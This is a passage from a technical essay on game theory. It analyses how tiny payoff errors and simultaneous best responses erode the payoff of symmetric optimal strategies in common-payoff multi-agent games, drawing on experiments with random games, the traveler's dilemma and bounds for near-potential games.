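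A stable strategy can still have a low payoff. Emmons and colleagues' workshop paper gives a game in which three agents each choose 0 or 1. The payoff is 1 if exactly two agents choose 1, and 0 if none do. Otherwise it is −1. The best shared strategy is for everyone to choose 0. It is strict, so small errors do no harm, but the team gets 0 when it could have got 1.

### Do the agents need different payoffs?

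Emmons and colleagues attribute the team's poor performance, even though every member acts on nearly the right payoff, to the agents updating simultaneously on "an objective that, after payoff perturbation, is no longer common". That sounds plausible, because Auto and Mobile each get a bonus that depends on their own destination, so their objectives are no longer quite the same.

Their paper doesn't test this explanation, but the taxi game allows a simple test in which both taxis' payoffs contain the same small error. Each taxi now receives the original payoff plus $\varepsilon$ for every taxi that drives to work.

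| | Mobile drives home | Mobile drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto drives home** | 1 | $2+\varepsilon$ |
| **Auto drives to work** | $2+\varepsilon$ | $1+2\varepsilon$ |

Each cell has one number because both taxis receive the same payoff, so this is still a common-payoff game. If Mobile tosses a fair coin, Auto expects $1.5+0.5\varepsilon$ from driving home and $1.5+1.5\varepsilon$ from driving to work, so Auto drives to work. Mobile does the same, and the original payoff falls from 1.5 to 1, as before. For any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, the perturbed payoff also falls, from $1.5+\varepsilon$ when both toss coins to $1+2\varepsilon$ when both drive to work.

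The result is the same because the two perturbations differ only in a payoff term that depends on the other taxi's action, and this term doesn't affect a taxi's own choice. Emmons and colleagues note in a footnote to their workshop paper that for every potential game there is a common-payoff game with the same best responses. For the tilted taxi game, it is the game in the table above.

In any common-payoff game, the full worst-case loss $L(s)$ is possible even when all the agents receive identical payoffs. Suppose that giving each agent $i$ a private bonus for playing $b_i$ leads to the worst outcome. Replacing the private bonuses with a shared one that pays every agent a small amount for each agent $i$ that plays $b_i$ changes neither the agents' best responses nor the loss. With $n$ agents, the shared bonus can add up to $n$ times the individual amount, but dividing it by $n$ keeps the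 perturbation within $\varepsilon$.

Differing objectives are thus enough to cause the loss at the coin toss, but they aren't necessary. When a team starts at an equilibrium and the error is very small, the loss occurs only if at least two agents are indifferent and move at the same time. Without indifference, no agent changes action, and if the taxis take turns, they end up at 2.

Simultaneous updates can break coordination even when the shared reward has no error. Kuba, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning*, give an example from cooperative reinforcement learning in which two agents share a reward of 2 if their actions differ, 0 if both choose action 0, and −1 if both choose action 1. If each agent chooses action 0 more than 60 percent of the time, each agent's best response to the other is action 1. If both switch to it at once, they get −1, the lowest reward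 in the game.

The 60 percent threshold is also the symmetric optimum. If both agents choose action 0 with probability $x$, the expected reward is $-1+6x-5x^2$, which peaks at 0.8 when $x=0.6$. At that point each agent is indifferent between the two actions. A training run that stopped at 60.1 percent would have found a nearly optimal shared strategy, but if both agents then switched to their best responses at the same time, the expected reward would fall from about 0.8 to −1.

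Kuba and colleagues call this the "Trap of Heterogeneity", but they also show that requiring all agents to use one strategy can greatly reduce the reward. In their example, an even number of agents $n$ gets 1 only if the first half choose one action and the second half the other, and the best shared strategy achieves only $2/2^n$ of that. For ten agents this is about 0.002. Engineers therefore have a good reason to let the agents differ, but if they do so by having every agent improve its own strategy at once, they risk the Trap of Heterogeneity. Kuba and colleagues say that several popular training algorithms fall into it. Their example of this trap covers only agents that jump all the way to a best response, while those algorithms usually take limited steps, so it shows a danger but doesn't predict how the algorithms will perform.

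*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) repeats the example and adds one in which two agents each choose a number and the shared reward is the product of the two. Suppose the agents start at 1 and −1, for a reward of −1, and each changes its number by three times the slope of the reward. If they update at once, the first moves to −2 and the second to 2, so the reward falls to −4. If the second agent waits until the first has moved, its slope is −2, so it moves to −7 and the reward rises to 14. The reward has the same saddle shape as the taxis' payoff, and again there is nothing wrong with it. Zhong and colleagues point to a similar failure in *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010), which studies how far the choice of equilibrium depends on which agents may revise their actions and when.

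The taxis can fail even without any error in their payoffs or their coins. At the coin toss, driving home and driving to work are each worth exactly 1.5. Suppose both taxis run the same code, which breaks ties by choosing the first action in its list. If "home" comes first, both drive home.

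## The size of the loss in randomly drawn games

The taxis lose a third of their expected payoff when both act on a tiny bonus for the same destination, and the four butlers lose all of theirs. These are teaching examples, though, and the losses might be smaller in ordinary games. Emmons and colleagues therefore generated several thousand common-payoff games at random, checked how often the best shared strategy randomises, and computed the worst-case loss when it does.

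### How the experiment worked

The games came from GAMUT, a suite of game generators that Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues (2004), in *Run the GAMUT*, built for testing game-theoretic algorithms. Emmons and colleagues used the three generators that can produce symmetric common-payoff games:

- RandomGame draws every payoff uniformly between −100 and 100.
- CoordinationGame draws a payoff between 0 and 100 if all agents choose the same action, and between −100 and 0 otherwise.
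- CollaborationGame pays exactly 100 if all agents choose the same action, and draws a payoff between −100 and 99 otherwise. Its results were nearly identical to CoordinationGame's, so the paper leaves them out.

The players are interchangeable, so the payoff depends only on how many of them choose each action. A game with two players and two actions therefore has three payoffs, while one with five players and five actions has 126. The experiment covered every combination of 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions, with 100 games of each class per combination.

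The next step was to find each game's symmetric optimum. Emmons and colleagues had shown in their workshop paper that this problem is NP-hard even for two players, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large game. They therefore searched from 20 random starting points and kept the best result. Ten searches used sequential least squares programming (SLSQP), a standard optimiser that repeatedly approximates the payoff by a simpler function and moves towards that function's best point. The other ten used the replicator dynamic, a model of evolution in which actions that do better than average become more common:

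$$\frac{d}{dt}s(a) = s(a)\,\big[U(a,s_{-i}) - U(s)\big].$$

Here $s(a)$ is the probability of action $a$, and the bracket is the difference between that action's expected payoff and the average.

For each RandomGame whose best strategy randomised, they then found the vanishingly small perturbation that would do the most damage, let all the agents best-respond at once, and recorded how far the original common payoff dropped. This drop is the loss $L(s)$ from the previous section, expressed as a percentage of the payoff before the update.

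### How often the best shared strategy randomises

This table gives the share of RandomGames whose best shared strategy was mixed.

| | 2 actions | 3 actions | 4 actions | 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 players** | 36% | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| **3 players** | 38% | 49% | 59% | 60% |
| **4 players** | 42% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| **5 players** | 45% | 48% | 49% | 47% |

That makes 748 of the 1,600 RandomGames, or 47 percent. These games are almost never degenerate, so by the theorem in the previous section each of the 748 optima is unstable. Each share comes from 100 games and has a standard error of about five percentage points, so I wouldn't read much into the drop from 59 to 46 percent between three and four players.

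None of the CoordinationGames had a mixed optimum, because the generator makes every outcome in which the agents match better than every outcome in which they don't. A team therefore does best by always choosing the action with the highest matching payoff.

The best shared strategy was also deterministic in 53 of the 100 RandomGames with five players and five actions. In these games, only 5 of the 126 payoffs belong to outcomes where everyone does the same thing, so the highest payoff is one of those five only 4 percent of the time. But like the ten robots, a large team often does better by settling for a fairly good outcome that it can reach for certain.

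### How much the unstable games lose

In the next table, the first number in each cell is the average loss among games with a mixed optimum. The second is the average loss over all RandomGames of that size. It equals the first number multiplied by the share of games with a mixed optimum, because the other games have deterministic optima and contribute zero.

| | 2 actions | 3 actions | 4 actions | 5 actions |
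|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 players** | 58.9% / 21% | 55.9% / 25% | 61.8% / 27% | 64.6% / 32% |
| **3 players** | 73.7% / 28% | 70.9% / 35% | 73.4% / 43% | 73.7% / 44% |
| **4 players** | 74.1% / 31% | 77.4% / 35% | 78.4% / 36% | 82.5% / 38% |
| **5 players** | 77.4% / 35% | 84.9% / 41% | 89.9% / 44% | 87.5% / 41% |

The average loss among the unstable games ranges from 55.9 percent, with two players and three actions, to 89.9 percent, with five players and four actions. Across all RandomGames, it ranges from 21 to 44 percent.

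The loss rises with team size mainly because a larger team has more possible payoffs, and the lowest of them tends to be lower. If the optimum randomises between two actions, two players can end up at three different payoffs and five players at six, and a perturbation can send the team to any of them. If payoffs ran from 0 to 1, the lowest of three independent draws would average 1/4 and the lowest of six would average 1/7. Starting from an expected payoff of 0.6, those are losses of 58 and 76 percent, close to the 58.9 and 77.4 percent in the first column. This is only a rough check, because the payoffs in games with a mixed optimum aren't quite typical draws. Extra actions raise the loss less reliably, perhaps because the optimum often leaves some of them unused.

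### The smallest case by hand

With two players and two actions, we can calculate the averages exactly. Let $a$ be the payoff if both agents choose the first action, $d$ the payoff if both choose the second, and $b$ the payoff if they differ. If each agent chooses the first action with probability $x$, the expected payoff is

$$U(x) = a x^2 + 2b\,x(1-x) + d(1-x)^2.$$

The slope is linear in $x$, going from $2(b-d)$ at $x=0$ to $2(a-b)$ at $x=1$. The payoff therefore peaks strictly between the two ends exactly when $b$ is larger than both $a$ and $d$. The three payoffs are independent draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the probability that the optimum is mixed is 1/3. In the experiment, the optimum was mixed in 36 of 100 games, which is well within sampling error of 1/3.

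When the optimum is mixed, its expected payoff is

$$U^* = \frac{b^2-ad}{2b-a-d}.$$

For the taxis, $a=d=1$ and $b=2$, which gives 1.5 as before. The two actions are tied at this point, so the worst perturbation leads to the smaller of $a$ and $d$, which is also the worst outcome in the game.

Now let the payoffs be uniform between 0 and 1, and write $a=yb$ and $d=zb$. Given that $b$ is the largest, $y$ and $z$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The factor $b$ cancels, and the fraction of the payoff that survives the update is

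$$\frac{\min(a,d)}{U^*} = \frac{\min(y,z)\,(2-y-z)}{1-yz}.$$

By symmetry, we can integrate this over the cases where $y<z$ and double the result. In those cases the fraction equals $1-\frac{(1-y)^2}{1-yz}$. Integrating over $z$ from $y$ to 1, and then over $y$, gives

$$\int_0^1\left[(1-y)-\frac{(1-y)^2\ln(1+y)}{y}\right]dy = 4\ln 2-\frac74-\frac{\pi^2}{12}\approx 0.200.$$

So about 40 percent of the payoff survives on average, and the mean loss is

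$$1-2\left(4\ln 2-\frac74-\frac{\pi^2}{12}\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{6}+\frac92-8\ln 2\approx 60.0\%.$$

Emmons and colleagues reported 58.9 percent. An average over 36 such games has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the two figures are consistent. Multiplying the exact loss by 1/3 gives an average of 20 percent over all games of this size, compared with 21 percent in the table.

### Where the percentages start counting

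This agreement is a little puzzling, because the calculation used payoffs between 0 and 1, while RandomGame payoffs run from −100 to 100, according to the paper. Adding 100 to every payoff doesn't change any agent's choices, but it does change the percentage loss.

In a game with $a=20$, $b=60$ and $d=-40$, the best shared strategy is worth 31.4 and the worst outcome is −40. The team therefore loses 71.4 points, or 227 percent of the original payoff. Measured from the bottom of the range, −100, the payoff falls from 131.4 to 60, a loss of 54 percent.

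The raw scale doesn't fit the reported figures. On that scale, the worst outcome of a two-by-two game is negative seven times out of eight, and any fall from a positive payoff to a negative one is a loss of more than 100 percent. An average of 58.9 percent would therefore be very surprising. The percentages would not even have a finite average, because some optima are worth almost zero and dividing by them gives enormous numbers. Dividing the average loss by the average starting payoff would avoid this problem but give about 360 percent.

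The most likely explanation is that the percentages measure payoffs from the bottom of their range, as if 100 had first been added to each payoff. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't explain how the percentages were calculated. One footnote counts against it, because it says the authors rescaled payoffs to between 0 and 1 only in a separate simulation of how quickly the replicator dynamic settles down.

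Another detail suggests that they rescaled more often than that. They ran the replicator dynamic in steps of size 1, which works for payoffs from 0 to 1 but not for payoffs from −100 to 100. If an action did 10 points worse than average, a single step would multiply its probability by $1-10=-9$, making it negative. The code may have handled this in some other way, but it is public, so readers can check.

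In the meantime, it's safer to use a measure that doesn't depend on where zero is. If we rescale payoffs so that 0 is the lowest possible and 1 the highest, the expected payoff in the two-by-two games with a mixed optimum falls on average from 0.60 to 0.25. This loss of about 35 percent of the range, or 69 points on the original scale, is still large, and an arbitrarily small error can cause it.

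### How far the results generalise

The percentages are averages over games, with the worst perturbation chosen for each game. Errors chosen less carefully do much less damage. The following averages are for two-by-two games with a mixed optimum, again on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Tiny bonuses for the two agents | Average payoff after the update |
|---|---|
| Chosen to do the most damage | 0.25 |
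| Both for the same action, picked at random | 0.375 |
| Each for an action picked independently at random | 0.56 |
| For opposite actions | 0.75 |

The payoff before the update is 0.60, so independent random bonuses lower it by only about 6 percent on average, and bonuses for opposite actions raise it. The worst case is also harder to produce in larger teams. If five agents each have two tied actions, the worst of the six possible outcomes may require bonuses for one action in two agents and for the other action in the remaining three. Identical copies with identical errors can't reach that outcome, since they all switch to the same action.

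The experiment also stops after a single update, so it doesn't show whether the team would recover in the next round or keep losing. The perturbed game may still have a good equilibrium despite the loss. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*, a 2026 paper, proves that if a symmetric equilibrium uses every action and meets a stability condition, every small enough perturbation leaves an equilibrium near it, even if the perturbation treats the agents differently. A team that moved to that nearby equilibrium instead of best-responding would lose almost nothing.

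The optima are also somewhat uncertain, because "best" here means the best of 20 searches. In RandomGames with two players and two actions, a single search matched the best result more than 90 percent of the time, but with five players and five actions the rate fell to about 30 percent. In that largest setting, all ten SLSQP searches missed the best result in 9 percent of games, and all ten replicator searches missed it in 13 percent. If the two methods failed independently, both would miss the true optimum in roughly 1 percent of games. The real figure is probably higher, because games that are hard for one method are likely to be hard for the other.

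I doubt that this changes the picture much. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (2023) describes local searches of this kind as often highly successful in practice, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. A search that stopped at a merely local optimum still found an equilibrium, so the loss calculated there is real for a team using that strategy. Certifying the optima should also be feasible for games this small. With two actions, the expected payoff is a polynomial in one variable, and a computer can find its maximum to any accuracy. NP-hardness becomes an obstacle as the number of actions grows. Ghosh and Hollender show that for two players, even finding some symmetric equilibrium, good or bad, is as hard as a broad class of problems that gradient descent can solve but that have no known fast general method.

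Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since 2022, though it wouldn't take much computing. The authors ran it for a few days on a large cloud machine and guessed that a modern laptop could handle a smaller version. In the closest later work, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues drew random payoffs that were highly correlated between the players but not identical, and found that simultaneous best responses behaved much as they do when the payoffs are identical. Their runs began from a single combination of actions, where each player almost always has a unique best response. A vanishing error doesn't change those best responses, so these results don't measure the loss at a mixed optimum.

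Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, allowed much larger differences between the players' payoffs. In their games, the two payoffs at each outcome are equal with probability $p$ and otherwise unrelated. For any $p$ above zero, however small, players who take turns best-responding and have enough actions will, with high probability, reach an equilibrium in which neither randomises, although it may not be a good one.

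The choice of games is the hardest limitation to overcome. Emmons and colleagues concluded that instability may be common if real games lack the special structure of CoordinationGames, but real games may have some other special structure. Nudelman and colleagues collected 122 sets of games that researchers had found interesting, and noticed that drawing payoffs uniformly at random would produce a game from any given set with probability zero. They warned against using an algorithm's results on random games to predict its performance on real problems, and I think the same caution applies to the losses here. The RandomGames differ from purely random games in that their generator makes the agents exactly interchangeable. Tewolde and colleagues argue that the exact matches between payoffs this requires are common in games designed by people, but unlikely when the payoffs come from a random distribution.

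All the games were also small, single-round matrix games. In principle, a matrix can represent a task with many steps if each action stands for a complete plan, but the number of plans quickly becomes enormous. Emmons and colleagues left experiments on such tasks to future work.

The share of unstable optima therefore reflects the game generator as much as it reflects teams. It is zero if agents always do best by matching, and about half if the payoffs are random. GAMUT also has a generator for dispersion games, in which agents do better by spreading out, but the experiment didn't include it. If interchangeable agents can always improve on identical actions by having one agent switch, as the taxis can, no deterministic shared strategy is an equilibrium. Every symmetric optimum is then mixed, so the share would be 100 percent.

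## Repeated updating: how small losses add up

Emmons and colleagues let their randomly drawn teams update only once. Agents that learn usually keep responding to each other, so suppose they take turns updating for as long as they like. No single update can lower the team's payoff by more than $2\varepsilon$, but how many such losses can occur in a row?

If every agent's payoff contains the same error, the whole sequence costs no more than a single update could. Let $u'$ be the slightly wrong payoff that they all share. An agent that best-responds while the others stand still never lowers the expected value of $u'$. So if the team starts at strategies $s$ and is at strategies $t$ after any number of turns,

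$$U(t) \ge U'(t)-\varepsilon \ge U'(s)-\varepsilon \ge U(s)-2\varepsilon.$$

A shared error did as much damage to the taxis as private bonuses did when they updated simultaneously. If agents take turns updating, a long series of losses is possible only when the errors differ between agents or change over time.

### A small bonus for everyone

Suppose each of $n$ taxis in a fleet can drive slowly to spare its own battery. Passengers then wait longer, which lowers the team's payoff by $\varepsilon$, but the taxi gets a private bonus of $2\varepsilon$. Each taxi gains $\varepsilon$ on balance, whatever the others do, so they all drive slowly and the team loses $n\varepsilon$. With 500 taxis and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 trips, the team loses five trips. The loss is the same whether the taxis slow down one at a time or all at once.

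Each taxi's payoff has now changed by $2\varepsilon - n\varepsilon$, so if there are more than two taxis, every taxi is worse off even by its own slightly wrong payoff. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

At the coin toss, where any bonus above zero was enough, we could replace the private bonuses with a shared one and get the same loss, but that doesn't work here. If every taxi received everyone's bonuses, the error in the shared payoff could reach $2n\varepsilon$, which is no longer small. Dividing each bonus by $n$ would keep the error within $2\varepsilon$, but with more than two taxis, a bonus of $2\varepsilon/n$ is less than the $\varepsilon$ lost by driving slowly, so nobody would drive slowly.

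A tilt can't do much more harm than this when agents take turns. A game with tilts is still a potential game, and its potential is the common payoff plus the bonuses agents are currently earning. If no bonus exceeds $\eta$, the potential is never more than $n\eta$ above the common payoff. No turn lowers the potential, so the common payoff can't end up more than $n\eta$ below where it started. Bonuses slightly above $\varepsilon$ would have made the taxis drive slowly, so their loss of $n\varepsilon$ is almost the largest that bonuses of that size can cause.

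### The traveler's dilemma

Errors that depend on what the other agent does can cause much larger losses. The economist Kaushik Basu gave an example in 1994, the traveler's dilemma. An airline has lost two passengers' identical antiques, and each passenger claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets a $2 bonus and the higher claimant pays a $2 penalty.

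We can read this as a perturbed common-payoff game. The common payoff is $\min(a,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the claims, and the bonus and penalty are an error of size 2. Without the error, both players claiming 100 is the best outcome and a strict equilibrium. With the error, the best response to any claim $b$ above 2 is $b-1$, which yields $b+1$. Here is what happens if the players take turns best-responding, starting at 100.

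| Turn | A claims | B claims | A receives | B receives | Common payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 (A moves) | 99 | 100 | 101 | 97 | 99 |
| 2 (B moves) | 99 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 3 (A moves) | 97 | 98 | 99 | 95 | 97 |
| … | | | | | |
| 98 (B moves) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 99 (A moves) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each undercutting step lowers the team's payoff by 1, well within the limit of $2\varepsilon=4$ for one update, but 98 steps lower it by 98. If both players move at once, they each drop by 1 per round and also end at 2.

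The only equilibrium is for both players to claim 2. If the claims match at any higher number, either player gains 1 by undercutting. If they differ, the higher claimant gains 2 by matching the lower claim. People often stop well above 2, but agents that keep best-responding continue down to 2.

Whether the claims slide depends on the size of the error relative to the steps between claims. A bonus of less than 1 wouldn't make up for the 1 lost by undercutting, so both players would stay at 100. But if they could claim any number of cents, a bonus and penalty of two cents would bring them down from 100 dollars to 2, in 9,800 steps of one cent. An arbitrarily small error can therefore destroy almost the whole payoff, provided that the game has enough actions, whereas the taxis' simultaneous loss needed only two actions per taxi.

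### Games close to a potential game

The traveler's dilemma is not a potential game, so the limit of $n\eta$ for tilts doesn't apply to it. But it is close to one, and Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Dynamics in near-potential games*, worked out how much of the behaviour of potential games carries over to games close to them.

The maximum pairwise difference $\delta$ measures how close two games are. It is the largest difference between the games in what an agent gains by switching actions, and it is at most $2\varepsilon$ for a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$. The traveler's dilemma reaches this limit, with $\varepsilon=2$ and $\delta=4$, because a player who switches from the higher claim to the lower one gets a bonus of 2 instead of a penalty of 2.

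The result for best responses uses a property of loops, which are sequences of one-agent moves that bring the team back to where it began. In a potential game, the movers' gains around a loop add up to zero, because each gain is a change in the potential. In a game at distance $\delta$ from a potential game, each gain is within $\delta$ of the change in that potential, so the gains around a loop of $N$ moves add up to at most $N\delta$.

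When randomly chosen agents best-respond one at a time, they either stop at an equilibrium or circulate forever among some set of outcomes. If they circulate, every move belongs to a loop that leads back to the same outcome. Nobody makes a losing move, so no single gain can exceed the sum of the gains around the loop. A loop that doesn't repeat an outcome has at most $h$ moves, where $h$ is the number of outcomes in the game. So after some finite time, the team only visits outcomes at which no agent could gain more than $\delta h$ by switching. The same proof covers agents that pick any improvement instead of the best one.

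In one of the paper's examples, this is enough to guarantee the best outcome. Two colleagues each choose whether to work, shirk at the office or shirk at home, and the common payoff is as follows.

| | Work | Shirk at office | Shirk at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 90 | −12 | 48 |
| **Shirk at office** | −12 | 0 | 24 |
| **Shirk at home** | 48 | 24 | 0 |

The perturbation gives one colleague 1 and the other −1 when they shirk in the same place. The distance is $\delta=1$ and there are nine outcomes, so the team must end up where nobody can gain more than 9. If either is shirking, someone can gain more than 20, so both end up working.

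The same bound doesn't rule out any outcome in the traveler's dilemma. Each player has 99 possible claims, so there are 9,801 outcomes and $\delta h$ is 39,204, but no player can gain more than 97 by changing their claim.

Even a tight bound wouldn't guarantee a good outcome. The slow-taxi example is a potential game, so its distance from the nearest potential game is zero, and the theorem correctly predicts that the taxis reach an exact equilibrium. But at that equilibrium they have lost $n\varepsilon$, and the theorem doesn't limit that loss.

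### Noisy and averaging agents

Candogan and colleagues give a guarantee about the payoff for logit response, in which the agent whose turn it is picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\text{payoff}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the amount of noise. In a common-payoff game, the share of time the team spends at each outcome $a$ is then proportional to $e^{u(a)/\tau}$. As the noise shrinks, the team spends nearly all its time at the best outcomes, because occasional mistakes let it escape from poor equilibria.

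After a perturbation, the outcomes at which the team still spends time as $\tau$ goes to zero have a common payoff within

$$4\delta(h-1)$$

of the best. Take the two taxis with an error of 0.01. There are four outcomes and $\delta$ is at most 0.02, so the taxis end up at outcomes worth at least $2-0.24=1.76$, which means that they split up.

This guarantee also weakens as the game grows. For the traveler's dilemma, it allows a shortfall of 156,800, and the players do end up at the worst outcome. As the noise vanishes, logit agents can settle only where best-responding agents could also settle, which in this game means both players claim 2.

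Steady noise makes the team less sensitive to errors in the shared reward, but noisy agents keep making mistakes. If $\tau$ stays fixed, a perturbation changes the long-run share of time at any outcome by at most $\delta(h-1)/\tau$, which goes to zero as the error does.

In fictitious play, each agent best-responds to the frequencies of the others' past actions. Its bound depends on the number of agents $n$ instead of the number of outcomes. Once the agents have a long enough history, the potential keeps rising as long as some agent could gain more than $n\delta$ against those frequencies. The frequencies therefore end up with a potential at least as high as the lowest among $n\delta$-equilibria. For the two colleagues, this means each works at least 88 percent of the time. For the traveler's dilemma, the lower bound is 2, since both claiming 2 is an equilibrium. Frequencies can also hide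 correlation between the agents' actions, as they did when the taxis drove to work half the time but always together.

Even these modest guarantees don't hold for games in general. Candogan and colleagues give a pair of two-player games that differ only slightly in one payoff.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | $\pm\theta$, 2 |

If the small number is $+\theta$, players who take turns improving their payoffs stop when both play B. If it is $-\theta$, the row player then switches from B to A, the column player follows, and they cycle through all four outcomes forever. At one point in each cycle, a player can gain 2 by switching, however small $\theta$ is. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo's *Learning in Near-Potential Games*, a shorter account of the same work, gives a similar example with three actions.

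Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, reached similar conclusions from an engineering problem. An agent loses contact with another agent whose choices change its payoff by at most $\varepsilon$, so it has to guess the missing information. Guessing introduces an error of at most about $\varepsilon$ in its payoff. In some potential games, this error makes every equilibrium arbitrarily bad, whatever reasonable rule the agent uses to guess. The results are slightly better in games with identical payoffs, but logit agents can still abandon a good equilibrium.

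Brown and colleagues also found that the total number of outcomes limits the damage in a potential game, as in the bounds above. In a common-payoff game, they found that logit response still favours the best outcomes if all the agents lose contact with the same unimportant agent. This fits the bound for shared errors, because agents that fill the same gap in the same way have the same slightly wrong payoff.

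### Errors that change before every move

When agents take turns, only the mover's payoff affects what happens next. So if a shared error can change before every move, it can have any effect that private errors can. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, we could give both players the mover's bonus or penalty at each turn, and their claims would still fall to 2.

*The Price of Uncertainty* (Balcan, Blum and Mansour, 2009) examines how much harm such changing errors can do. Its agents have costs instead of payoffs, and they may misjudge those costs, or the costs themselves may fluctuate. For example, an inaccurate clock might distort a computer job's estimate of a machine's speed, or the weather might change the delay on a road.

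Before each single move, an imaginary adversary multiplies or divides the costs by up to $1+\varepsilon$ and chooses which agent moves. The price of uncertainty is the most by which the social cost, measured with the true costs, can rise:

$$\max\frac{\text{social cost after any number of moves}}{\text{social cost at the start}}.$$

A price of 1 means the errors can never raise the cost. The errors are relative, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$ a cost of 500 can look like 505.

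These agents don't always have identical interests. In a cost-sharing game, for example, each user of a road pays only a share of its price, while the social cost is the total that all users pay. But their interests are nearly aligned, because Balcan and colleagues chose potential games whose potential stays fairly close to the social cost. In cost-sharing games with $n$ agents, the two differ by at most a factor of roughly $\log n$. Without errors, turn-taking could therefore raise the social cost only modestly.

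Errors can let each move raise the potential by a factor of up to $(1+\varepsilon)^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a hundred moves that each raise it by the maximum factor would multiply it by 7.3. Whether this can happen depends on whether the agents ever run out of harmful moves.

### Best responses and mere improvements

An agent that takes any apparent improvement can do far worse than one that always takes the largest. Balcan and colleagues show that this can happen even with a single agent, a traveller choosing a route. Suppose the route has 20 stages and the traveller picks one of two roads at each stage. The first road always costs 1. The second costs $1+\varepsilon$ at the first stage, $1+2\varepsilon$ at the next, and then $1+4\varepsilon$, with the extra cost doubling at each stage.

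We can write each route as a binary number, with a 0 for each cheap road and a 1 for each expensive one. Route $b$ then costs $20+b\varepsilon$, so moving from route $b$ to route $b+1$ adds $\varepsilon$ to the cost. If an error makes one road on the current route look more expensive by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, the next route up looks no worse. Any larger error makes the next route look strictly better, so the traveller switches. Then the error moves to another road, and the traveller switches again.

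With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the traveller can switch from one route to the next until reaching route 1,048,575, which uses every expensive road. Each switch adds 0.001 to the cost, and together they raise it from 20 to about 1,069, a factor of 53.

A traveller who best-responds would compare the two roads at every stage. The errors can make the expensive road look as good as the cheap one only if its extra cost is at most $2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$, which happens only at the first two stages. The total cost would never be more than $3\varepsilon$ above the minimum.

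The same contrast appears in cost-sharing games with many agents. Suppose agents travel through a network with $m$ roads, and at least $k$ agents share each combination of start and destination. If they best-respond, the price of uncertainty is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{k}\right)^m.$$

For 100 roads, 100 agents per journey and errors of 10 percent, this is about 3.3. Growth is limited because an agent can always join a route that others with the same journey already use. On average, those agents pay at most $1/k$ of the cost of all the roads used so far, so a best-responding agent won't open new roads that cost much more than that. Each road can be new only once, so there are at most $m$ increases. When few agents share each journey, this protection disappears, and large enough errors can multiply the cost by a factor proportional to the total number of agents. If agents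 accept any apparent improvement, the price can grow exponentially with the number of roads, as it did for the lone traveller.

In set-cover games, mere improvements are much safer. Each of $n$ agents picks one of the sets available to it, and the users of a set split its cost. Balcan and colleagues prove that the social cost can rise by a factor of at most about

$$(1+\varepsilon)^{2mn}\log n,$$

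where $m$ is the number of sets. They picture a stack of chips on each set, with one chip per user. The $j$th chip in a stack is worth the cost of the set divided by $j$, so the top chip is worth the share that each user currently pays. When an agent moves, the top chip of its old stack moves to the top of its new one. Each move can raise the chip's value by a factor of at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2$. A chip has only $mn$ places where it can be, and if it returns to a place, its value is what it was before, so we can ignore the detour. However long the agents go on, at most $mn$ increases count for each chip.

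With 10 sets and 20 agents, the first factor is about 1.5 for $\varepsilon=0.001$ and about 53 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. *The Snowball Effect of Uncertainty in Potential Games* (Balcan, Constantin and Ehrlich, 2011) studies these games further. *Algorithmic, Game Theoretic and Learning Theoretic Aspects of Distributed Optimization* (Ehrlich, 2016) gives the full account, including a bound that no longer depends on the number of agents and limits the rise to a factor of order $\log m$ when $\varepsilon$ is at most about $1/m^2$. This bound helps most when many agents share a few resources.

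For β-nice games, Balcan and colleagues could allow errors of up to about 3 percent in games of any size. A potential game is β-nice if a high social cost always means that individual agents have a lot to gain:

$$\text{social cost} \le \beta\times\text{optimum} + 2\times\text{total available gains}.$$

The last term adds up what each agent could gain by best-responding alone. Traffic games in which delays grow linearly with the number of users are β-nice with $\beta=2.5$.

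If the social cost is more than $2\beta$ times the optimum, the available gains add up to more than a quarter of that cost. A randomly chosen agent that best-responds then lowers the potential on average, even if an error misleads it somewhat. The expected social cost in these traffic games therefore stays within a constant factor of its starting value, for any number of moves. This result depends on agents best-responding and on the adversary not choosing who moves. Agents that accept any improvement can stay put until a harmful move looks attractive, so random order doesn't protect them.

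A small change in the rules can greatly increase the possible loss. If jobs choose among identical machines, the load on the busiest machine can rise by a factor of at most $2(1+\varepsilon)$. With only two machines, this load can grow exponentially with the number of jobs if some jobs run faster on one machine and some on the other. For 200 jobs and errors of 5 percent, it can rise by a factor of at least about 105.

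### How errors spread through a network

The most precise result concerns consensus games, in which each of $n$ agents in a network chooses red or blue, and its cost is the number of neighbours with the other colour. A link is bad if the agents it connects have different colours. When an agent switches, its cost changes by the same amount as the number of bad links. So although the agents' costs differ, each responds exactly as it would if they all shared the goal of having few bad links. Without errors, the number of bad links never rises.

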